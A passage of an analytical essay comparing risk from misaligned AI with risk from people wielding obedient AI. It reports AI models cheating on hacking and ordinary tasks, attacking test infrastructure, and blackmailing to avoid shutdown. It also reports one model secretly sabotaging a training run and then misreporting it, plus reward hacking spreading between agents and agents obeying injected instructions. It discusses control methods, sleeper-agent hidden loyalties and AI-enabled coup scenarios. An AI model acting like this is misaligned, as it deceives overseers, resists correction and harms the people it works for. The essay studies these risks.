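Cutting the power would have been less effective in a case that AISI reports from its own tests. Staff had set up a hacking task wrongly, which made it impossible to solve. The model they were testing wrote some code and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Code that a model leaves running on somebody else's computer doesn't stop when the model does, so one would have to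 find that computer as well.

### Blaming the instructions

Gyges thinks that getting machines to follow instructions, which was expected to be hard, either never was or no longer is, because the people working on it succeeded. On this view, when something goes wrong, the cause is usually bad instructions. The AI systems that broke into important things had been told to hack and hacked the wrong things, which Gyges calls a reasonable mistake. Gyges also expects the problem to shrink, since smarter systems are better at working out what people really want.

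Blaming the instructions does not rule out misalignment, because bad instructions are one of its ordinary causes. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are skeptical of stories about rogue machines, trace misalignment to the difficulty of specifying an objective completely and correctly. Wiener's bottle factory was misaligned even though it followed its instructions perfectly. Much of what Gyges offers as an alternative to misalignment is therefore a description of it.

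Models have also misbehaved when nothing was wrong with their instructions. Each of AISI's hacking tasks asks a model to find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and sets rules about what is out of bounds. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke these rules or took a shortcut outside the task. Nobody prompted the models to cheat, but every model sometimes tried to. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software to see if it would leak the answer. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, based on 475 runs of each model.

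In some runs, the model's written reasoning raised the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took the action anyway. It's hard to see how a clearer instruction would have helped. Other runs fit Gyges better. When AISI asked about the runs afterwards, models often described a forbidden action as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. AISI says that its term "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. It relied on an automated monitor that could miss cases, so the true rates of cheating may be higher.

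These results don't support the prediction that the problem will shrink by itself as models become more capable. The problem didn't decline steadily across the three OpenAI models, and AISI found no clear trend with capability across developers. AISI concluded that how a company trains a model matters a good deal, as well as how capable the model is.

### Are people really afraid of companies?

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang instead asks why anyone believes in runaway AI. His 2017 essay for BuzzFeed, which the blog kottke.org quotes at length in *Ted Chiang on the similarities between “civilization-destroying AIs and Silicon Valley tech companies”*, begins with an example of Elon Musk's. A strawberry-picking machine improves itself until it decides that the best plan is to destroy civilisation and cover the planet with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd. Chiang suggests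 that technologists take it seriously because they already see their own companies pursue growth single-mindedly and ignore the damage.

Chiang argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that people could just as easily imagine it as a benevolent genie, or as a mathematician who spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans. If nothing about the technology favours a ruthless version, it makes sense to look at the people who imagine one to explain why they do. Chiang accepts that their fear is probably genuine, but he thinks it reflects their inability to see moderation as a virtue.

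The weak point is the premise that nothing favours the ruthless version, because the third step of the machine-agency argument, about resources, gives a reason to expect that version. One reader of the blog Slate Star Codex applied this step to Chiang's harmless mathematician, arguing that a powerful system that cared only about theorems would have a use for the atoms in your body, because it could build more of its brain out of them. Another reader pointed out that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, there is little reason to assume that most would be safe to live with.

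Those readers were commenting on Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, in which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018) replied to Chiang. Alexander agrees that companies and imagined superintelligences are alike. He calls both optimisation processes, which push towards one measure of success and neglect everything else that people care about. The people who make up Facebook know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on this. This is also a good reply to Gyges's hope that smarter systems will work out what people want, because a system may work it out and still steer towards something else.

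Alexander is puzzled that Chiang treats the likeness as a reason to dismiss the fear. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he says, but nobody concludes that fusion power is impossible. If anything, stars show that fusion works. In the same way, companies show that something without a mind of its own can steer towards a result that hardly any of the people inside it would choose. Alexander is also wary of explaining fears as projection, because the method can be applied to anything. He uses it to "prove" that physicists believe in black holes because superstar physicists like Einstein suck up the money that should go to the humanities. He adds that the theory came from Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not from Silicon Valley, and that technology billionaires took it up later.

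Several readers reasonably complained that Alexander gave no reason of his own to expect dangerous AI. The comparison with companies shows that unintended steering is possible, but not that AI systems do it. Unlike an AI system, a company is also full of people who can refuse an order or talk to a journalist.

Others thought Alexander had missed Chiang's real subject, which was capitalism. Chiang's 2021 remarks on the *Ezra Klein Show*, quoted by kottke.org in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, support this reading. He said that most fears about AI are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it against us, and that we would worry much less if the whole world were run like Denmark, with universal health care and a strong safety net. He was thinking mainly of job losses, and he allowed that not all technology would become benign. His position is closer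 to a ranking of dangers than a denial. Free health care would make unemployment less frightening, but it wouldn't stop a model from looking for the answers to its test. Weaker competition might, if it gave developers time to train the model better. In that case, Chiang would have an argument for the root-cause version.

### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely and that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, and they don't claim that AI systems always do what people intend. They argue that capability becomes dangerous only when it brings power, meaning the ability to change the outside world, and that people can prevent AI systems from gaining that power. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that this can be prevented, so they concentrate on making sure that a powerful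 system would be on our side, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep systems from becoming powerful.

They complain that discussions of control focus on two extremes: leaving safety decisions to the model, or having a person approve every action, which soon turns into rubber-stamping. Engineers already use many methods in between. Auditors can examine a system before its release and regularly afterwards, and monitors can alert a person when it departs from its expected behaviour. A circuit breaker stops the system automatically at a set threshold. Under "least privilege", a rule from computer security, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible, or set a simpler and more reliable AI system to oversee a more capable one. Many of these methods work even if nobody knows what the system is aiming at, which is an advantage over alignment.

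They also expect ordinary caution to filter out bad systems. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paper clips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paper clips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. And they think badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes that organisations behave this way. AI companies are in a race, and a company that tolerates some errors may move faster than one that doesn't. The American military already uses AI widely, and the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's most advanced model for all lawful purposes. People have kept giving models more access even though they know models sometimes deceive. Even if a model rarely fails, one failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

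The filter can also fail when nobody rushes. It catches systems that misbehave during the early, low-stakes trials, but not the kind in the fourth step of the machine-agency argument, which can recognize the trials and behave well in them. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it. But AISI found that neither asking the models nor reading their reasoning reliably revealed the cheating. AISI did often catch it by combining manual review with its automated monitor, so Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that several imperfect checks are enough.

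Their optimism depends partly on AI not becoming much more capable than people who work with AI. To let others test this assumption, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In September 2026, AFP reported, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. In a separate comparison by Metaculus, ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie. These results cast serious doubt on the prediction, which may already have failed.

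### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic reported tests of "agentic misalignment", its term for an autonomous AI agent that pursues its own motive against its user's instructions. The tests placed models from across the industry in fictional companies, where reaching an objective or staying switched on could require causing harm. In the best-known scenario, models read in an email that an employee was having an affair, and some threatened to reveal it to avoid being shut down. Other scenarios involved corporate espionage and murder, according to the follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026).

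Summerfield and colleagues think that studies like this prove much less than the headlines suggest. The researchers who wrote the blackmail scenario acknowledged in their supplementary material that it closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The scenario shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often one would do so in a real office. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and her admirers didn't ask how often such an apt combination would occur by chance. The excitement ended after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

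If a story makes it obvious what the main character is supposed to do next, a model that commits blackmail is following instructions, as Gyges says models do. Summerfield and colleagues give a clear example from another study, in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects. When the model did so, the researchers warned that models might hide their abilities, but the result was equally good evidence that models do as they are told.

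This is a strong objection to claims about how common such behaviour is or what motivates it. It is weaker against the claim that AI systems sometimes steer towards things nobody asked for. One clear case would establish that, even in an artificial setting, as long as the setting didn't effectively instruct the system to behave that way. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out such a case, and they say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

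One scenario in the follow-up comes closer to a clean test. A model works as the main research agent on a fictional AI project, and the next training run is due to remove the parts of an AI model involved in introspection. The agent has objected that this is bad for that model's welfare, but the project lead has overruled it and restricted its right to post. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found that the training program would load any suitable file from a certain temporary folder. It put a file full of zeros there so that the procedure would do nothing, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted what it had done only after the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file. This fits the test for steering almost exactly, because the system found another route after one was closed.

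Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and used another model to classify the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of its runs and concealed it in 11. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once. The other ten models never concealed one in their 200 runs, although all ten sometimes blocked or altered the training run and told the team. If the scenario had amounted to an order to sabotage the training run in secret, these ten would presumably have obeyed it too.

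The exact rates mean less, because the researchers were deliberately looking for failures and refined the scenario by trying it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Another scenario gives some support to the comparison with an actor. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a fictional company founder. In one run it helped him hide from investors a $35,000 payment to himself, and in another it leaked the facts to a lawyer and warned the investors after he had told it to stop. It is hard to tell from these two runs what GPT-5.5 "wants".

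*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) supplies the kind of comparison groups that Summerfield and colleagues found missing. "Reward hacking" means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Gyges could fairly call that a bad instruction, because it implies that only the tests matter. But Vaid also gave agents a new problem with nothing to copy. Of those that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The two groups differed in what they had seen, so a bad instruction can't easily explain the gap.

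### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan, which tests AI models for harmful behaviour, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 software environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared storage, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

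| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

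Nobody told the agents to cheat, and no affair or looming shutdown pushed them into it. People who fear misalignment can also point out that even the lowest cheating rate in the table is 0.8%, not zero. If that rate held in everyday use, agents would cheat on 8,000 of every million such tasks.

The spread is just as useful to people who say that the danger lies with companies. The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Google's models alone ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Cheating at a given rate therefore doesn't look like a fixed property of machines that learn. If developers can bring the rate down this far, a company that sells a model with a rate above 50% has chosen to do so and can reasonably be asked to defend that choice. The low scores also support Gyges's belief that work on getting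 AI to follow instructions is succeeding, at least in some places.

They give less support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected owners to withdraw and redesign a system that took its goals too literally. xAI and Google released theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody has put Grok 4.7 in charge of a power station and that the filter they have in mind gets stricter as the stakes rise, but the tracker can't be used to test that reply.

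The comparison can't prove that training choices caused the differences between the models, since the models differ in many ways at once. The ranking near the top is also uncertain. Faisal reports a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

A low score on a test may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test improved their results on that test but not in separate audits. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which helps, but a developer can still train on similar tasks. Vaid found that agents which rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. Companies increasingly run agents in teams,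 so tests of a model working alone may understate how often it would misbehave in use.

### From cheating to catastrophe

Together, these tests refute the simplest form of the claim, that AI systems only ever do what somebody told them to. They don't show that the unintended behaviour would lead to a catastrophe, because deleting another team's file is far less serious than endangering a society.

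Most failures that people report outside the laboratory are also small. The website behind Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports from users whose AI agents misbehaved. An AI classifier rated about 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% (121) severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about an agent that wiped their files than about one that reformatted them.

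Misalignment would become catastrophic only if an unintended aim outlasted a single task, the system had enough power to pursue that aim against resistance, and people failed to stop it. There is some evidence that bad habits outlast a task. Vaid's agents carried their cheating over to a new problem, and Faisal reports an August 2026 finding by Anthropic that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misalignment. There is much less evidence about power and resistance. AISI's warning is a reasonable forecast that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often.

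Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares it to nuclear war, because the risk from AI depends on billions of decisions that people have yet to make about using it.

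The second comparison seems better for judging the overall size of the risk, which laboratory experiments won't measure. But experiments can answer some narrower questions, such as whether a system will ever hide what it is doing from the people in charge, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did. None of these experiments has tested whether any system could keep that up for months against people who suspected it and were trying to stop it.

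## How to judge whether people using obedient AI could cause a catastrophe

Suppose developers solved misalignment, so that every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted. Very few of the dangers described by the machine-agency account would remain. Those described by the human-agency account would be as worrying as before, and perhaps more so, because the systems would obey a tyrant as fully as any other operator.

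People who claim that the danger is people, not machines, often don't explain how a bad operator would get from a useful tool to a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) examines how AI could bring about extinction, irreversible collapse or a permanent loss of human influence. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that AI could concentrate power while behaving just as its operators intend, but they point out that concentration alone isn't a catastrophe. They ask anyone who proposes this route to catastrophe to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

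The second requirement is harder to meet. Powerful people did a great deal of harm before AI existed, and courts, voters, strikes, mutinies, rival states or old age eventually stopped most of them. Anyone proposing a route to catastrophe has to explain how AI would affect those checks.

Sienicki and Sienicki also express the chance of recovery as a probability. Let *p* be the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and let *Q* be the chance that, if one happens, humanity still avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The chance of a permanent disaster through such a catastrophe is then *p* × (1 − *Q*). With invented values of 10% for *p* and 90% for *Q*, it is 1%. They add a separate term for permanent disasters that happen without any such catastrophe. This term matters a great deal here because a seizure of power might kill hardly anyone.

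### Why a coup needs people

In August 1991 a group that included the head of the KGB and the Soviet defence and interior ministers tried to take over the Soviet Union. They formally commanded almost every armed person in the country. But the KGB's special forces would not storm the building where the plotters' opponents had gathered, some army units changed sides, and the coup collapsed within three days.

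*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this kind of dependence. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep turning up. Each of these people can obstruct him a little by refusing, and they needn't be brave or democratic to do it. A conscript may refuse to shoot because his sister is in the crowd, and a colonel may hold back because he expects the plotters to lose. Each refusal also makes the plot look weaker, which encourages others to refuse. Filan (2025) interviews Davidson about the report in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, beginning with how people stage coups without AI.

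AI labour would remove the veto by replacing the people who hold it. Protesters can't persuade an obedient machine to change sides, and a general strike achieves little if machines can do the strikers' jobs. A ruler could even replace the supporters who helped him into power, which would protect him against being overthrown by them, one of the usual ways dictators fall.

Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to one leader, and they worry most about this happening in armies. A head of state might insist that military AI systems put his orders ahead of the law. Robots and drones that had replaced soldiers would then carry out a coup if he told them to. Armies would normally be slow to adopt fully autonomous weapons, but fear of a rival could hurry them. Loyal systems in the civil service could also help a leader censor, spy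 on and prosecute his opponents until no election could remove him.

The second factor is hidden loyalty. An AI system might appear to serve the public while working for one person or a small group. The heads of AI companies are best placed to arrange this, and the report describes how one of them could. He first replaces most of his research staff with AI systems that answer to him. He tells those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which passes it on to the one after. Governments and armies buy these systems because they work well and pass their tests. Once enough of them are in place, they act for him. No employee has to know about the plan. The basic idea is more than speculation, because researchers have already trained small "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a certain trigger appears.

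A secretly loyal AI system is hard to place on either side of the debate. If an army bought one, the system would be perfectly obedient to the person who planted the loyalty but badly misaligned from the army's point of view.

The third factor is exclusive access to the capabilities that would help with a coup, such as hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategic planning. The risk depends on how far the plotters' capabilities exceed everyone else's. A company that automated its own research might pull far ahead of its rivals, and a few executives or officials might then keep its strongest AI to themselves, citing security. They could use it to take control of an army's robots, or to design new weapons without any engineers who might talk to a journalist. They wouldn't have to defeat the whole army, since some past coups needed only a few battalions, as long as the other forces stayed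 out.

This account explains very well why refusals and strikes would stop working, but it is less convincing about the years before that. Machines will replace soldiers and officials gradually, and in the meantime those people can object to whom the machines obey. The open version of the plot therefore needs a great many people to watch it happen and do nothing. The hidden version avoids this problem, but the machines' secret loyalty has to survive several generations of systems and every test that suspicious buyers can think of. Exclusive access also has to last long enough to matter, and other companies and states will have capable AI of their own.

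Gyges's objection that AI lacks its own power supply and armed guards has less force here, because a president already has both.

Today's AI agents would guard a ruler poorly, because they don't reliably obey their owners. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to mislead AI agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a computer. Each agent had an owner, but it tended to satisfy whoever spoke to it most urgently, recently or forcefully. One agent stored a link to a "constitution" that came from someone other than its owner, who could keep editing the text. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues think part of this weakness is fundamental, because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and can't reliably tell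 them apart.

A plotter with many AI agents could lose control of them if they obey anyone who sends a persuasive message. The same weakness could let an outsider take over someone else's AI workforce. Shapira and colleagues describe many cases of misbehaving software, but they use the word "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions, so they don't treat these cases as excusing anyone.

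### The price of watching everybody

A coup only gets someone into power. For autocracy to last, the means of correction have to keep failing for decades, and in the past that took an enormous number of people. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million, or one for every 180 people, as well as at least 170,000 informants. It still couldn't read or listen to everything, and its staff and informants could be lazy, lie or lose faith in the regime.

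A rough calculation shows how AI changes this. Suppose a language model reads 10,000 words a day from every person in such a country, including messages, posts and transcripts of phone calls. That is about 13,000 tokens, the word fragments companies use to price their models. A small commercial model might cost about ten cents per million tokens, so reading one person's words for a year would cost about 47 cents. Reading the whole country's would cost about $7.6 million, barely enough to pay two hundred officers at today's wages. This leaves out the cost of collecting the messages, but phone companies and online platforms already pay much of that.

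The model could be useful to an autocrat even if it made many mistakes. Suppose that 1,600 of the 16 million people are organising against the government, and that the model catches them all but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. About 160,000 innocent people would then make up 99% of its list. A police force that had to prove its cases in court could do little with such a list, but an autocrat could run a slower and better model over it for very little money. If some innocent people still suffered, the rest might become more careful about what they say.

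Surveillance lets a government block correction early. An opposition movement begins with a few people finding each other, and a government that reads everyone's messages can arrest them long before any soldier has to face a crowd. It can also arrest generals who start to discuss replacing the leader. Together with an AI workforce, surveillance deals with two of the main threats to a dictator, the public and his own supporters.

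Obedient AI doesn't remove every threat to an autocracy. Rulers die, although one could order his AI systems to obey a chosen heir. Foreign states can defeat a regime or outlast it. So the case that AI could make autocracy last much longer is a good deal stronger than the case that it could make autocracy permanent. Permanence seems to require a regime that rules the world or has nothing to fear from outsiders. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a society's failure to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that it never will.

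Sienicki and Sienicki's third kind of permanent disaster, in which humanity loses its influence over the future, fits a dictatorship slightly awkwardly. It more easily fits a future in which people gradually hand their decisions over to machines, because a dictator with obedient machines is a human being who still has plenty of influence, even though nobody else has any. They leave open how influence must be spread among people before it counts as humanity's. Most readers would probably call one man's permanent rule a disaster for humanity, but that is a moral judgement that can't be derived from a formula.

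### Who sets the limits

If AI can do the work of soldiers and secret policemen, the companies that supply it gain something like the power those people had to refuse orders. In early 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic quarrelled in public. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, attributes the start of a worldwide debate about AI in war to this quarrel and to reports that American forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

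The Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes" sounds modest, and there is a serious argument for it. Legislators and courts set the limits on what an army may do, and nobody elected Anthropic. Anyone who accepts *AI-Enabled Coups*, which lists the heads of AI companies among the possible plotters, should worry about a company having the power to forbid a military operation.

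The opposing argument is that the law lags behind the technology. Many legal limits on surveillance date from a time when watching someone took a team of officers, so most people went unwatched even where the law allowed it. In many countries the police need no warrant to read public posts. If a model can read all of them every day, a government could watch nearly everyone without breaking any law. A leader who intends to stay in power may also get the law changed. A supplier's refusal would then act as a check on that leader, much as the refusal of the KGB's special forces checked the coup plotters in 1991.

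But a developer's refusal is a weaker check than the old one. The plotters in Moscow needed thousands of people, any of whom might refuse, whereas a government that wants an AI model needs only one willing supplier. If Anthropic refuses, another developer may agree, and nobody can withdraw a model once the government has downloaded its weights. The quarrel doesn't show that the Pentagon was planning an abuse, but the state and the developer each claimed the right to set the limits, and a victory for either would leave the decision with a few people.

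### A ship, a school and a war

War could turn influence into harm faster than any dictatorship could. The best-documented near miss so far is the false report about a Chinese ship, Johnstone's main example. Lillis and Cohen broke the story for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), which dates the incident to the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) sets out the sequence of events.

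1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Its familiar format apparently made it look like any other report.
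4. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". US Central Command, which is responsible for American forces in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Feng (2026) notes in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

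The chatbot made a factual error, and people made the error dangerous by passing it on unchecked in a form that hid where it came from. This wasn't misuse, because nobody wanted a false report, and there is no sign that the chatbot was misaligned and steering towards a false answer. Strictly speaking, the case falls outside the assumption that AI does exactly what its operator wants, since an obedient system can still get facts wrong.

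The case also has a structural side. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy to put leading AI models in the hands of three million military and civilian staff. Officials argue that the United States must not fall behind China. Different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, and Schuler adds that they have no single standard for checking AI output. A more careful analyst would have prevented this mistake, but other analysts will still work under the same pressure.

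By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, though, the ship is an example of correction working, if barely, because somebody looked at the evidence in time. For a catastrophe to follow, American forces would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both governments would have had to keep escalating. Sienicki and Sienicki's discussion of war suggests that correction could fail because some uses of AI shorten the time people have for checking and political judgement, and because in a military crisis the other side may take an error for a deliberate act. People have hours to recheck a mistake about a slow cargo ship, but they might have only minutes if the mistake is about incoming missiles, and a war could start without either government wanting one.

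In another case from the same war, correction came too late. An American missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people, and many critics blamed AI. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were at fault. The Decoder reports that the military used AI to pick thousands of targets and missed a note that identified one of them as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led some of the Pentagon's early AI work, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also said that the targeting profession had declined over two decades, so that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. If so, the Pentagon gained a much faster way of choosing targets when it had few experts left to check them. Shanahan is surely right that the command had no excuse, but an explanation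 that mentions only the humans leaves out AI's part in giving them so many targets to check.

Schuler reports that Anthropic disrupted an Iran-linked user who had directed Claude to help build software for tracking American naval forces from public information. The user also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems. This is a plain case of misuse, in which the problem was that Claude did much of what the user asked.

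The developer could step in here because the user was working through its service. It couldn't have done so with an open model, which people can run and alter on their own computers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the American government's review process for AI models exempts open ones, including many from Chinese firms. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy said this made no sense, since open models can be just as dangerous.

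The same problem arises with biological weapons, where a small group might do enormous harm without controlling a state. Sienicki and Sienicki treat such a group's effective capability as depending on what its members could do unaided, what the AI can do, and what else they have access to, which for a weapon would include a laboratory. To measure the AI's contribution, researchers have to compare people who use it with similar people who have only ordinary sources. Good answers to written questions don't show that anyone could succeed in the laboratory. The first half of the standard, how influence becomes harm, is therefore hard to meet. The second half is easier to meet here than in any other case, because nobody can undo the spread of a contagious disease.

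### Where present harms fit

Most of the harm people do with AI today is of a different kind. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. Families lost their savings and sometimes their homes. Correction took years, but journalists, members of parliament and the courts eventually exposed the injustice, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The affair easily meets the first half of the standard but not the second.

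The same test applies to the harms that Gebru, Bender and their co-authors listed in their reply to the pause letter, and to the biased decisions that other critics stress.

| Present harm | Who can still correct it | What would have to change for it to become catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions about benefits or policing | Courts, journalists, voters | Officials can no longer overrule the system, and its victims have nobody to appeal to |
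| Exploitation of workers and mass data theft | Unions, courts, legislators | Hard to say for the exploitation; the data could feed a system of political surveillance |
| Synthetic media | Rival news sources, fact-checkers | Governments can't establish the facts during a military crisis |
| Concentration of power in a few companies | Competitors, regulators | A few owners gain exclusive access to systems strong enough to defy the regulators |

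Scholars of AI ethics have a good argument against using such a table to put present harms second. They say that present harms build the institutions from which larger ones will come, and that a society used to putting up with them will be badly placed to resist the larger ones. A leader who wants an AI civil service loyal to himself will find it easier to create if ministries are already used to letting software decide and citizens are used to getting no explanation. The surveillance state needs records of what everyone does and writes, and companies have been collecting these for years to sell advertisements.

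This argument is persuasive about autocracy, and it also fits the Chinese ship, where the danger came from an ordinary habit of trusting a tidy document. It works less well for hidden loyalties, which a few people in one company could plant even in a country with excellent courts and fair benefit systems. It hardly works at all for biological weapons. The case against present harms doesn't depend on it either, since exploiting data workers is wrong even if it never leads to anything worse.

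How people fix a present harm also matters. Engineers could fix a biased face-recognition system by making it equally accurate for everyone, but that would also give a future dictator a better tool. Limits on what data governments and companies may collect, and a right to appeal to a human official who can overrule the machine, would help the people such systems mistreat now and would also leave a dictator with weaker tools.

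## How to compare the size of the two risks

A reader may accept that AI systems sometimes act on aims nobody gave them and that people with obedient systems could cause a catastrophe. Proponents of the ranking version of the claim also say that people are the bigger risk, but they often don't explain which of at least five possible meanings of "bigger" they have in mind.

One risk may be *more likely* than another over some stated period, or *worse if it happens*. It may come *sooner*, which is part of what Lazar and colleagues meant when they put the rogue human ahead of the rogue AI. It may be *better evidenced*, which makes the estimate more reliable, but not necessarily higher. Insurers know far more about house fires than about huge solar storms, but that doesn't tell them which could cost more. Or it may be *easier to reduce*, which matters a great deal when deciding how to spend a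 budget.

A risk that comes sooner isn't always more urgent, because a later one may take longer to prepare for. If a danger is ten years away and its remedy takes fifteen years to develop, work on the remedy needed to start five years ago.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose, using made-up figures, that over some period there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment and a 6% chance of one that people cause using AI that does what they tell it to. The human-caused catastrophe is then three times as likely.

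Now suppose half of the misalignment catastrophes would end in extinction, but only a twentieth of the human-caused ones would, since most people who start wars or seize power want people left to rule over. The chance of extinction is then 2% × 1/2 = 1.0% from misalignment and 6% × 1/20 = 0.3% from people, so misalignment ranks first.

Finally, suppose the same effort would cut human-caused risk by 10% but misalignment risk by only 2%, because people have more practice at restraining each other than at restraining machines. Human-caused risk again ranks first, whether the aim is to prevent all catastrophes or only extinction.

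| Measure | Misalignment | People | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | 2% | 6% | People |
| Chance of extinction | 1.0% | 0.3% | Misalignment |
| Catastrophe risk that the effort removes | 0.04 points | 0.6 points | People |
| Extinction risk that the effort removes | 0.02 points | 0.03 points | People |

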